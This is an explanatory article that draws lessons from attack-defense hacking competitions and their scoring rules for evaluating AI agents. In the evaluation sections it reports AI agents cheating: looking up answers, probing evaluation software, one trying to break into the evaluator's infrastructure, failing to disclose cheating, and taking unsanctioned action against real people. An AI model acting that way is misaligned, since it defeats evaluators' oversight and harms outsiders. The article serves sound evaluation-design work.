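# What attack-defense hacking competitions teach about testing AI agents against adversaries

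## How attack-defense competitions work and what a valid evaluation is

An attack-defense competition is a hacking contest in which each team defends its own copy of a set of programs while attacking the other teams' copies. It is one form of capture the flag, a family of computer security contests. The best-known of these contests has been held at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, since 1996. Universities run others to teach security.

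Researchers now put AI agents through similar exercises. An AI agent here is a language model that can run commands, read the output and continue for many steps without a person's help. Researchers want to know how well these agents hack and defend, and whether the safeguards around them work. Competition organizers ran into many of the same problems first. For more than twenty years, they have rewritten their rules in response to players who score points in unintended ways or "defend" a program by switching it off.

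### Puzzles and live opponents

Most capture-the-flag contests have no live opponent. The most common format is the jeopardy competition, a set of separate puzzles, according to Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) in *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency. One puzzle might be an encrypted message with a weakness in the cipher, another a web server to break into. Each hides a flag, a secret string that a team enters on a scoring site to prove its attack worked and earn points. Because teams can't touch each other's puzzles, weak teams can work at their own pace and still benefit from taking part. In *Ten Years of iCTF*, Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues (2014) liken the puzzles to a take-home test. They run the iCTF, a long-lived student contest based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and they think only contests with live opponents deserve to be called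 capture the flag.

In an attack-defense competition, the organizers give every team an identical server running several services. Each service is a useful program, such as a web forum, that the team must keep running and in which the organizers have deliberately left vulnerabilities. A team that finds a flaw in its own copy knows both what to fix and how to break into the other teams' servers. It must decide which to do first, usually with too few people and too little time.

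Attack-defense contests are hard to run. In 2014, Vigna and colleagues counted only 8 among the top 50 competitions on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests. In *Capture the Flag* (2016), Genovese, then a DEF CON organizer, showed the whole jeopardy scoring rule as a single database query, while the slide for attack-defense scoring read "aww jeez". Uneven teams are also a problem. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that a strong team can take over servers early and then patch them so well that some other teams may never land a successful attack.

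### One round

The game runs in rounds, or ticks, of fixed length. After each round, the flags change and the organizers update the scores. A program called a checker, or scorebot, does most of the refereeing by using each service as a customer would to see whether it still works. In *CTF Gameserver*, reusable software behind a contest called FAUST CTF, a controller keeps track of the current round and the flags that are due, and the checker places the flags on the teams' machines and later fetches them.

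Suppose two teams, North and South, each run a copy of a small social network, an example from Vigna and colleagues. The round begins when the checker logs in to an account on South's copy and posts a status message, which is the flag. Only the organizers know the account's password, so nobody else can read the message in normal use. The checker does the same on North's copy with a different flag.

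North's players study their own server and notice that a malformed request shows anyone's status without requiring a password. They send that request to South's server, read the message and submit it to the organizers. Meanwhile, South's players find the same flaw and repair it, so that their server requires a password again.

Then the checker returns. It logs in properly, requests the message it left, and tries other things an ordinary user might do. If all of that works, the service counts as up. If South had deleted the page that displays messages, neither North nor the checker could have read the message, and the service would have counted as broken. This check concerns availability, meaning how well a defended system still does its job, in function and in speed.

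Scoring comes last, and its rules vary considerably between contests. Under the rules Genovese described, a team in a game of N teams can lose N − 1 points per round for theft from a service, and it loses 2(N − 1) if the service is unavailable. With only North and South playing, those losses are 1 point and 2 points, so South does better to leave a flawed service running than to shut it down. New flags arrive in the next round, and North's attack on South no longer works.

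### From a shared target to machines playing alone

At first, the organizers of DEF CON's contest set up one vulnerable host for everyone to attack, and whoever broke a service first got its points. In 2002 they instead gave each team an identical copy to run and defend. *Hit 'em Where it Hurts* (Doupé, Egele and colleagues, 2011) reports that later DEF CON contests mostly kept this design. Identical copies make the scores easier to interpret because every team starts with the same flaws, and a gap between two teams cannot come from one having an easier server.

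The iCTF adopted the design and grew from 7 teams in 2003 to 123 in 2013, according to Vigna and colleagues. (*iCTF*, a history by Shellphish, the hacking team that organizes the contest today, puts the number of teams in the first contest at 14.) More than 280 teams took part in 2017, when the organizers first admitted teams from outside universities, and almost 400 in 2019. The iCTF switched to jeopardy-style challenges in 2023, but other contests still use the attack-defense format, including FAUST CTF, for which CTFtime lists 140 teams in September 2025.

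DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a competition for machines without human players. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams entered, and each had to build a machine that could find, prove and repair flaws by itself. In the qualifying event, the machines had 24 hours to work through 131 unfamiliar programs. Seven advanced to the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, which lasted 96 rounds. Rounds averaged a little under six minutes, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. The winner, a system called Mayhem, was the first machine invited to DEF CON's own contest (DARPA, 2016).

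*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by the designers of the scoring, explains that a machine scored by supplying a proof of vulnerability instead of a stolen flag. This proof is an input or program that triggers a flaw while the referee watches, for instance by making the service leak four bytes from a protected page of memory. In the qualifying event, the organizers also ran the same set of their own reference attacks against every contestant. For the final, they dropped these and relied on the contestants to attack each other, under a format called consensus evaluation, in which teams hand in their patched programs and every other team may inspect them. The seven machines proved a vulnerability in only 20 of the 82 services.

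### What a test of an AI agent measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI agent can do when it tries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, runs many hacking evaluations. Some are single tasks with a hidden flag, much like jeopardy puzzles. Others take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an agent can carry out a multi-step attack. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on December 2 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest range AISI has built. Once models do that well, a wrong score has practical consequences, because governments and companies use these results to judge what a model could do to a real network.

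In a red-team evaluation, someone attacks an AI system or its safeguards to find where they fail. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an agent still work if the agent itself works against them. An AISI team does this kind of work on the monitoring systems AI companies use internally.

All of these tests depend on construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to build tests for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a test of a language model into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. For a hacking evaluation, the phenomenon might be the ability to break into networks, the task a simulated network with a flag at the far end, and the metric the share of attempts in which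 the agent submits the flag. The flag is evidence of a break-in only if the agent could not have obtained it another way.

Test designers often do not check such links. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 published benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kearns (2026) complains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, even though a model may have met the test questions in training and the answer key may contain mistakes.

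A score is too high when an agent reaches the goal by a shortcut that doesn't require the skill being tested. An unintended solution is a route to the flag that the task's author did not foresee, whether or not the rules allow it, and some unintended solutions are good hacking. Cheating is reaching the goal by an action that is out of scope or that the rules forbid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word in this sense, without implying intent to deceive. Its examples include looking up solutions on the internet and probing the evaluation software in case it leaks the answer. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and the institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

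The opposite error, a score that is too low, gets less attention. Some tasks require more than the skill they are meant to test. In Bean and colleagues' review, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can make a model fail even when it knows the answer. Other tasks are broken. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that it had no solution, and even a highly skilled agent would have scored zero without cheating. The agent under test instead wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI writes that the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure setup, in which case the impossible task might have been recorded as solved.

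An agent may also score poorly because it refuses the task or gives up early, which the score doesn't distinguish from inability. This is one good reason to run capability evaluations with fewer restrictions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Loosening restrictions also carries risks. The same report describes how agents in a July 2026 test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

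### Ranking players and estimating a level

Competitions are useful for learning how to test AI agents mostly because the referee's job is similar. In both settings, a program has to decide without human judgment whether an attack worked and whether the defended system is still usable, and the contestant may be very good at exploiting programs. For example, Vigna and colleagues disguise the checker's connections because a team that could recognize them could keep its service working for the checker alone. The same problem can arise when the contestant is an AI agent.

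The two fields have also started to merge. AI Village's *HalCTF* was a contest for autonomous agents at DEF CON in August 2026. In 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity AI*, pitted AI agents against each other in 23 fifteen-minute attack-defense matches. Two of the seven researchers work for the company that makes the agent software, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4, is now old, so the absolute numbers matter less than how much they change with the definition of success. The defending agents patched at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of cases. The figure fell to 23.9% when success also required the service to stay fully available, and to 15.2% when it also required keeping every attacker out.

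A competition exists to rank its entrants, and the ranking can be right even when much of the measurement is bad. If a service turns out to be impossible to exploit, every team scores nothing on it and their order doesn't change. An evaluator wants to know how capable one agent is, and the same broken service lowers that agent's score. Live opponents also make scores harder to interpret. In Balassone and colleagues' matches, where both sides ran the same model, the most common result was a draw in which neither side captured a flag and both kept their services up. Such a draw doesn't show whether the model was good at defending or bad at attacking. This hardly matters for awarding a prize, but an evaluator would need to know.

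The larger gap is in effort. People enter competitions because they want to win. DARPA paid its winner $2 million, and Genovese's slide on how players spend their time allows for one shower, two meals and three hours of sleep. When people this motivated fail to solve a problem, the most likely explanation is that it was hard, but that inference is much weaker when an AI agent fails.

Human teams' scores can also understate their ability. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, most teams did not use network filters, a defense the rules allowed. Price and colleagues learned from interviews afterwards that some had feared the performance penalties, so the scores did not reflect what those teams could have built. Evaluators can also question AI agents, but the answers are less useful. The models in AISI's study did not reliably disclose their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half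 the time.

Organizers can also punish teams that break the rules. The Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, the rules for DEF CON's 2018 contest, threatened to disqualify any team that attacked the game's infrastructure and reserved the right to ban people for more than a year. Evaluators can't punish a model this way. They can discard the run, secure the test environment better, or press the developer to train the behavior out, though AISI thinks that training may not be easy. A rule that works in competitions because players fear for their reputation may therefore do very little in an evaluation, even with the same wording.

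For this reason the Cyber Grand Challenge is a less exact precedent than it looks. Its contestants were machines, but the people who built them wanted the prize money, designed them with the scoring in mind, and could explain their choices afterwards.

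## Writing the scoring rule

Teams play for whatever the scoring rule rewards, which may not be what the organizers wanted. Price and colleagues, who had to turn DARPA's goals for the Cyber Grand Challenge into a scoring formula, started from four properties. The rule should be fair, with no built-in advantage for any method of finding or fixing flaws. It should give teams no reason to collude. It should be relevant to the real world, putting the machines under the same pressures that companies put on security products. And it should be automatic, because there would be far too many submissions for human judges.

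No known technique can find every exploitable flaw in a program, so the designers judged a patched program by the attacks it withstood. They also had to score whether it still worked, because a program that does nothing can't be exploited.

### One formula, two versions

For each program, a machine could submit a patched replacement and a proof of vulnerability. Its score for that program was:

Score = Availability × Security × Evaluation

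In the qualifying event, the organizers added up these scores over all the programs. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and dropped if the patched program failed functional tests or used noticeably more time, memory or disk space than the original. Security was 0 if the patch stopped none of the organizers' reference attacks. If it stopped at least one, security was 1 + ½(R + C). R reached 1 when the patch stopped all the reference attacks. C was 1 if the patch also stopped every attack that other contestants had submitted, and 0 if any got through. A patch that stopped all the reference attacks but not all the contestants' attacks earned 1.5. Stopping only contestants' attacks left security at 0, a precaution against teams that might register fake rivals. Evaluation, the attack term, was 2 if the machine's own proof of vulnerability worked and 1 if it didn't.

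In the final, the organizers added up the scores across programs and rounds. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the program that round, and 1 if any rival did. It no longer depended on reference attacks, which the designers expected to stop working once the machines began replacing programs. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine attacked successfully, so an attack that worked on two of them gave 1.33. Whenever a machine replaced a program, the program's availability fell to 0 for one round while rivals inspected the new version. The designers wanted this to resemble the cost of downtime at a company and to stop teams from relying on constant replacement.

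The table below shows the scores for four simple strategies, assuming perfect patches and leaving out the round of replacement. For the final, it uses Price and colleagues' example of a two-team game in which the opponent does nothing.

| Strategy | Qualifier | Final, against an idle opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Defend only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
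| Attack only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Do nothing | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

In the qualifier, a machine needed a working patch to score at all. A successful attack doubled its score but was optional, because the designers did not want to shut out purely defensive machines. In the final, a machine that did nothing scored 2 a round for every program that nobody broke into, the same as a machine that had patched the program perfectly. It still scored 1 when a rival did break in.

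### Multiplying and adding

Price and colleagues multiplied the terms to signal that all mattered and that a team could not win by excelling at only one. Four invented contestants, each scored from 0 to 1 for availability, security and attack, illustrate the effect of multiplying.

| Invented contestant | Availability | Security | Attack | Sum | Product | Product, last two marks raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
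| All-rounder | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 1.54 |
| Beginner | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Shuts its service down, attacks well | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the component scores are added, the contestant that shut down its own service wins, and one that did nothing outscores a beginner. Multiplying them reverses both results, because a zero in any component makes the total zero.

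Organizers who add separate scores together can also discourage shutdowns, but they have to get the weights right. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022) gives the example of Locked Shields, a large annual exercise run by a NATO-affiliated center, where teams defend the networks of a fictional country. The organizers make uptime worth at least as many points as repelling attacks, so a team gains little by taking its systems offline.

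The last column of the invented table resembles the Cyber Grand Challenge final, where security and evaluation each ranged from 1 to 2. A contestant that neglects one of these loses half its possible score instead of all of it, and doing nothing beats the beginner again. When terms are multiplied, the penalty for neglecting one depends on the lowest value it can take. Security could fall to zero in the qualifier, but availability was the only term that could do so in the final.

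A product also spreads measurement errors. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, its account of finishing third in the final, compared the availability scores that teams received in each program's first round, before anyone could have patched it. The programs were identical, yet the luckiest team's average was 1.6 percentage points above the unluckiest team's. Because availability multiplied everything else, Shellphish calculated that swapping the two teams' luck would make up for a 3.2% difference in total score. The gap between second and third place was 2.9%. (Shellphish was the unluckiest team.)

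### When patching pays

Under the rule for the final, each team had to decide for each program whether to patch right away or wait to see if anyone attacked.

Suppose the evaluation term stays at 1, and a patch works at once and slows nothing down. The program then scores 2 in an untouched round, 1 in a round when a rival breaks in, and 0 in the round when the team replaces it. A team that patches in advance loses the 2 points the program would have earned in the replacement round. A team that waits loses nothing if no attack comes. If one does, it loses 3 points, 1 in the round of the attack and 2 in the replacement round. If the probability of attack is p, a team that waits loses 3p points on average. Patching first is therefore better only if 3p is greater than 2, or p is greater than two thirds.

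The machines proved that 20 of the final's 82 services (24%) were vulnerable. At that rate, waiting loses an average of 0.73 points per service, compared with 2 for patching first.

The calculation slightly favors waiting because it assumes that a team can respond immediately. According to Team Shellphish, patches took effect two rounds after submission, so a team that learned of an attack from the round's results could be hit again before its replacement began. It would then lose 4 points by waiting, and the threshold would fall to one half. More generally, a team hit in k rounds before the replacement round loses k + 2 points, and its threshold is 2/(k + 2). With attacks on 24% of services, waiting was still slightly better for a team hit in six rounds before the replacement round, since its threshold was 25%.

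Waiting to patch looks better when patches are imperfect. A team loses 0.1 points a round if a patch reduces availability by 5%, for as long as the service stays in play, and a team that patches everything loses these points even on services nobody attacks. Shellphish's machine produced patches for 78 of the 82 services and had to withdraw 17 of the patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much.

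Shellphish had expected about 70% of the services to be broken into, based on the share that contestants had crashed in the qualifier. That is just above two thirds, so the team patched almost everything. It lost around 17,000 points to the rounds of downtime on the official scoreboard, which multiplied the formula's result by 100. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Scores as of this round* gives the maximum for one challenge in one round as 400.) By Shellphish's own count, its machine broke into more services than any other and lost flags on the fewest, yet it finished third with 254,452 points. The team later replayed the recorded game and found that its machine would have scored 267,065 without any patches, enough for second place. Patching a service only after attacking it, on the theory that rivals would copy the attack, would have scored 271,506 and won. First place paid $1.25 million more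 than third.

These replays assume that the other machines would have behaved the same way, so the exact figures are uncertain. Shellphish estimated that a machine that did nothing would have scored 255,678 points, more than five of the seven finalists. In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) had already calculated a similar score, 258,500, from DARPA's round-by-round data. Either score would have earned third place and $750,000. Both could be too high, because they don't count attacks that failed against the patched programs but would have worked on an unpatched one.

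Mayhem won with 270,042 points, even though data reached it so slowly that it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. In fuzyll's table, its score from round 71 to round 94 is identical to that of the imaginary idle machine.

Price and colleagues concede that reference attacks in the final might have brought out more of the patching ability the machines had shown in the qualifier. fuzyll also points to the missing reference attacks but thinks the design was sound, and that idleness scored well because the machines were still weak. Better attackers would have made patching worthwhile, but this means the value of a patch depended on the skill of the other machines. We therefore can't tell from the final score whether a machine that rarely patched was a poor defender or a good judge of the odds.

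### A fixed pool of points

For several years, teams at DEF CON played for a fixed number of points. According to the *final writeup* (2013) by Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group then running the contest, each of the 20 teams started with 2,500 of the 50,000 points. (The organizers called these points "flags" and the stolen secrets "tokens".) A team whose secret was stolen lost 19 points, one for each opponent, and the teams that stole it split them evenly. A team therefore got all 19 if it was the only one to break into a service, but only 1 if every other opponent did too. This made rare attacks worth more than common ones, and the organizers didn't have to guess in advance which services would be difficult.

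The fixed pool also limited how much a team could gain from a single service. Order of the Overflow (2020), who ran the contest later, describe zero-sum scoring as a way to prevent one very successful attack from deciding the game. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2015 def con ctf final scores* (2015) reports that each team's copy of each service started with 1,337 points that year. By the end, five of the 15 teams had no points left on a service called rxc, so further attacks on their copies would have earned nothing. The overall winner, DEFKOR, held about a third of the points that rxc had started with.

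In 2013, teams with few points had little worth stealing, while teams with many points were more likely to capture an attack and reuse it against others. This made the game harder for the leaders. Teams that attacked well but neglected their defenses lost points faster than they could win them back. A fixed pool of points can therefore punish one-sided play without multiplying any scores.

Who receives the points also matters. In 2015, a team lost 14 points for a failed availability check, the same as for a theft, but its 14 opponents shared those points equally. Suppose only one team, a close rival, was stealing from a service. Each theft moved 14 points from the victim to the rival, changing the gap between them by 28. If the victim switched the service off, it still lost 14 points but the rival gained only 1. The gap changed by 15, so switching off was better. With the doubled downtime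 penalty that Genovese presented in January 2016, the victim would lose 28 points and the rival would gain 2. The gap would change by 30, so keeping the service running would be slightly better.

For an evaluator, the main problem with this method is that the average score never changes. If every contestant becomes twice as capable, they still share 50,000 points. The scores can rank a group of AI agents, but they can't show whether this year's group is better than last year's.

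The 2013 contest also had a scoring bug. Points that didn't divide evenly among thieves were supposed to go back into the game, but a programming error left them with the organizers. Legitimate Business Syndicate let the results stand because the teams had chosen their actions under the rule as it ran. The same concern applies when evaluators rescore old runs of an AI agent under a corrected rule. If the agent could see its score or knew how it would be calculated, it might have acted differently under the new rule, so running the test again is safer.

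### Choosing a rule for AI agents

An evaluator has to decide whether to report one number or several. Balassone and colleagues gave each side in their AI matches a single score, the sum of up to 300 points for captured flags and up to 200 for uptime. In a match on a machine called Uriel, both sides found and patched a vulnerability. In one on a machine called Maryam, neither side found anything. In a third, one side stole a flag worth 100 points and lost 100 for downtime, while its opponent kept everything running and stole nothing. All three matches ended 200–200. Of the 11 matches that had a winner, only 3 were won by capturing flags, so most victories depended on which side did less damage to its own uptime.

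Separate scores would have shown these differences. The results in Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* list separate scores for attack, defense and "king of the hill", a contest for the best solution to a shared task. The team A0E finished just ahead of Sauercloud, 712 points to 672, but it was much stronger at attack and defense and far weaker at king of the hill. Mäses and colleagues show the same pattern in three Locked Shields teams with nearly equal totals. Two had kept their services running more reliably, and the third had repelled attacks better.

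Scoring attack separately also matters when the purpose is to judge danger. DARPA wanted defensive tools, so it made sense for the qualifier to give no points to a machine that only attacked. Under that rule, a model that could break into every target but patch none of them would also score zero, even though a government might want to know about it.

If a single figure is needed, the choice between multiplying and adding the component scores depends on whether strength in one area can make up for failure in another. For defense it usually can't, because a secure service that no longer works is useless to its owner, so multiplying usually fits better. The simplest form of product is a pass/fail test that requires several conditions at once, as Balassone and colleagues' strictest definition of defense does. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks four properties of a recorded benchmark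 result and reports each one separately, along with whether all four hold.

Sums are better for tracking partial progress. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) compares an agent's work with a human-written solution and takes a weighted sum of six factors, including reconnaissance, exploitation and efficiency. If the weights were equal, an agent with zero for exploitation and full marks for the other five factors would score 0.83 out of 1. Such a score could help a developer decide which skill to improve, but it would be poor evidence that the agent can hack.

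Evaluators should also find out what an agent scores for doing nothing, which is easy to test. The benchmark τ-bench has agents handle customer requests under a company's rules and grades them largely on the final state of a database. When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never looks at the request can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run satisfied 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

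Whether doing nothing should score zero depends on what the test measures. In a test of patching skill it should, which requires an attack on every service that an unpatched copy will fail to stop. In a test of judgment, leaving a system alone may be the right decision, so the idle score is better used as a baseline. Such a baseline also helps interpret the Cyber Grand Challenge, where Mayhem earned 47% of the maximum possible points and fuzyll's idle machine earned 45%. Mayhem covered less than 4% of the distance between the idle score and the maximum. No machine could realistically have reached that maximum, since it required breaking into every rival's copy of every service in every round, but the 4% is a much better guide than the 47% to what Mayhem's attacks and patches added.

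## Checking that a defended system still works

A program that ignores every request is perfectly secure, so a test of defense also has to measure whether the system still does its job. Contestants will look for shortcuts to pass that part of the test too.

### Functional tests and performance limits

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, each program's author also wrote a generator that could produce thousands of test cases. Each case contained an input and the logic for checking whether the program responded correctly. The organizers ran these cases on a contestant's patched program and compared the number it passed with the number the original passed.

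A patched program can pass every functional test and still be too slow to use. According to Price and colleagues, many security products have failed to catch on for this reason. The organizers therefore measured how much each patch increased the program's processor time, memory use and file size. They divided the increase in file size by four, then took the largest of the three figures as the program's overhead. Availability, the first term in the scoring formula, was the lower of the functional score and the performance score.

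In the qualifying event, teams lost nothing for an overhead of up to 10%. Beyond that, the performance score fell quickly, reaching zero at 100%. The allowance covered a patch that made the file 40% larger, but not one that used 40% more memory. For the final, the organizers cut the allowance to 5%, which they considered closer to what industry demands of a security product. They also began measuring elapsed time, which caused further problems.

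Slowness wasn't always the defender's fault. In the final, each team's services shared one host, and one team wrote attacks that sent the victim's program into an endless loop after scoring, which used up processor time and could slow the victim's other services. Another team's machine withdrew patches that worked perfectly, because a different program on its host was taking too much processor time. An evaluator who wants to score each service's availability separately should give each one its own processor time and memory.

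### Padding that paid for generic defenses

The Cyber Grand Challenge's organizers preferred patches that corrected the specific flaw over generic defenses, which a machine can add to any program without understanding what is wrong with it. One example is control-flow integrity, which makes a program check as it runs that it only jumps to places its author intended. Such checks take time and memory, so a tight performance limit was supposed to discourage them.

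Some services used so few pages of memory, the fixed-size blocks that an operating system allocates, that a single extra page could reduce availability to zero. To leave room for legitimate patches, the organizers padded each program with an embedded PDF document and made the program compute a checksum over it. *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a thread on the Dailydave mailing list, gives the file's name as CGC_Extended_Application.pdf. The services needed neither the document nor the checksum. Teams could discover this during the test runs before the final, and they were free to delete both.

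As an invented example, suppose a service needs 2 pages of memory and the organizers add 20 pages of padding. A patch that needs one more page now has an overhead of 4.5% instead of 50%, which is within the allowance. But a team that deletes the padding can expand the useful part of the program from 2 pages to 23. It loses no points, because the whole program is still only one page larger than the original.

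Price and colleagues found that many replacement programs used far less memory or processor time than the originals. They conclude that availability limits alone can't force contestants to write targeted patches for small programs. An evaluator of AI agents could run into the same problem with any limit set relative to an inefficient original. Setting the limit relative to the most efficient version that passes the functional tests would leave the agent less spare memory and processor time. If the method of defense matters, restricting it directly is safer.

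### The Superman defense

Some teams at DEF CON protected their services without repairing them. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building Capture the Flag* (Genovese, 2018) lists two forms of what the organizers called the "Superman defense": blocking opponents' network addresses and preventing the service from reading the flag. A team could prevent the service from reading the flag by wrapping the vulnerable program so that it couldn't open the flag file. An attacker might then use any flaw to take over the program and still not get the flag.

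Both methods are reasonable security practices. Companies block hostile addresses, and a program shouldn't be able to open files it doesn't need. The organizers objected because they wanted a contest in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and these defenses turned it into a contest in administering an operating system.

The trick was also easier because ordinary users of the service didn't need the flag file. But in the iCTF's social network, the checker reads the flag as an ordinary user would, so a service that can't read its own flag fails the functional test. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals* says that organizers can design services to resist the Superman defense, but that it's much easier to deny teams that kind of access to the machine.

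The organizers tightened access over several years. In 2013 they gave the teams and the services accounts with limited privileges, and in 2015 they restricted which operating system functions a service could call. By 2017 everything ran inside a limited emulator, a software imitation of a computer. Order of the Overflow, which took over in 2018, ran all the machines itself and, for most services, severely limited which files teams could patch and how many bytes they could change.

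The organizers also stopped awarding points for uptime. Instead, teams submitted each patch for functional tests, and the organizers deployed it only if it passed. Order of the Overflow's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem* explains that when the organizers were players themselves, losing points to checks during the game had always frustrated them.

This arrangement keeps out patches that break a service by accident. It is weaker against patches designed to pass the tests and then bring the service down. A team could gain from such a patch because it earned a defense point whenever attackers exploited another team's copy of a service but not its own. In Order of the Overflow's *dc ctf 2021 finals* (2021), the organizers say they will inspect patches by hand after deployment and disqualify any team that uses one, even retroactively. The threat of disqualification does little to deter an AI agent, so an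 evaluator should keep testing a patch after deployment, preferably with cases the agent hasn't seen.

Checks can also be wrong. In 2020, Order of the Overflow couldn't fit a service called bdooos into the new system, so they brought back checks during the game for that service alone. If a team's copy failed, the service's web page disclosed its flag, and old flags stayed visible afterwards. A configuration error was also keeping new flags from reaching the right copies of the service. When teams complained about stale flags, the organizers assumed they meant the old ones that were still visible, and took hours to notice the error.

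To catch faulty availability checks, Legitimate Business Syndicate entered a secret extra team with a private copy of each service and ran the checks on those copies too. When a check fails on a copy that no contestant has touched, the fault lies with the check or the service. Evaluators of AI agents could easily run their own checks on an untouched copy.

### Checking 31,350 services every minute

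In *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, Pihelgas (2019) describes the system he helped build for Locked Shields, a NATO-affiliated exercise. In 2018, 22 teams each defended 140 hosts with 1,425 monitored services. The system checked all 31,350 services at least once a minute and made about 34 million checks in 16 hours of play. A team could earn up to 20,000 points for availability, about a third of all positive points.

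Each service had a weight W, set by its importance. A team received W^U points for a service that was up for a fraction U of the time. The table below shows the points for services with weights of 1,000 and 100.

| Uptime | Downtime in 16 hours | Points if W = 1,000 | Points if W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 933 | 95 |
| 90% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 501 | 63 |
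| 50% | 8 hours | 32 | 10 |

The penalty is harsh because companies often expect their systems to be up 99.9% of the time. It also penalizes the defenders of an important service most for the first hour or two of downtime. The organizers replaced this formula in 2021 with an S-shaped curve. Mäses and colleagues explain that the curve is based on the idea that users tolerate a short interruption, then quickly lose patience, and finally don't care whether a service is up 5% or 10% of the time. They admit that nobody has established whether real users feel this way.

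Some teams tried to fool the checks by setting up dummy programs that answered any connection, or by replacing a working website with static copies of its pages, which looked normal but had no database behind them. Pihelgas and his colleagues responded with checks that behave more like customers. On a shopping site, for example, a check might log in, put items in the cart, pay, and then confirm that the purchase appears under previous orders. But such checks are hard to debug when they break, and a broken one can report a healthy site as down.

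Locked Shields also employs people to act as users. They work through a list of things the systems should be able to do and open a support ticket when something fails. The longer the ticket stays open, the more points the team loses. Mäses and colleagues report that these people can spot mock systems built to satisfy the automated checks. Pihelgas proposes another way of detecting mock systems: comparing the availability record with the attackers' reports. If the checker found a service working while the attackers found it offline, someone should investigate.

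Attackers in the exercise usually steal and alter data first and leave attacks on availability until the end. Overprotective defenders therefore cause most of the lost uptime, according to Mäses and colleagues.

### AI agents in 23 matches

The Claude Sonnet 4 agents in Balassone and colleagues' fifteen-minute matches were often overprotective too. Each side received an identical Linux machine on the training platform Hack The Box and ran one agent to attack and another to defend. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only the address of the opponent's. The defenders were told to keep services running, warned about uptime checks and forbidden to block all incoming connections, which ruled out one version of the Superman defense.

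With two sides in each of 23 matches, there were 46 deployments.

| Result | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker captured a flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender patched, kept full availability and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

Twelve matches were draws. In nine of them, both sides kept full availability and neither captured a flag. The paper credits three wins to captured flags, but in two of them each side had captured a flag of the same value, so uptime decided 10 of the 11 matches that had a winner.

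The agents could write careful patches. On a machine called Opera, a web page let visitors run any function they named, and the defending agent limited them to three harmless date and time functions. This stopped the attack without removing the feature, and the machine kept its full availability score. But defenders frequently changed things that weren't vulnerable, such as remote login settings, and lost uptime as a result.

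Defenders that never patched kept full availability in 14 of 21 cases, compared with 11 of 25 for those that did. They also did better when success required keeping intruders out, accounting for 11 of the 18 deployments that ended with full availability and no intruder. These results don't show that patching was a mistake, because on some machines neither side found a flaw, which left the defender with nothing to patch and the attacker with no way in. When attackers are weak, the absence of an intruder is poor evidence of how good a defender is.

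Balassone and colleagues conclude that the defenders' advantage disappears once defense has to preserve availability. The percentages support this. They also make the stronger claim that attack and defense are near parity, because the difference between 28.3% and 23.9% isn't statistically significant. With so few matches, that is weak evidence of equality. They estimate that the true difference could be anywhere from 22 percentage points in the attackers' favor to 14 in the defenders'.

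The comparison also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The paper tightens its definition of a successful defense twice, but it always counts an attack as successful if the attacker gains access. If attackers had to capture a flag, their success rate would be 13.0%, slightly below the rate for defense under the strictest definition.

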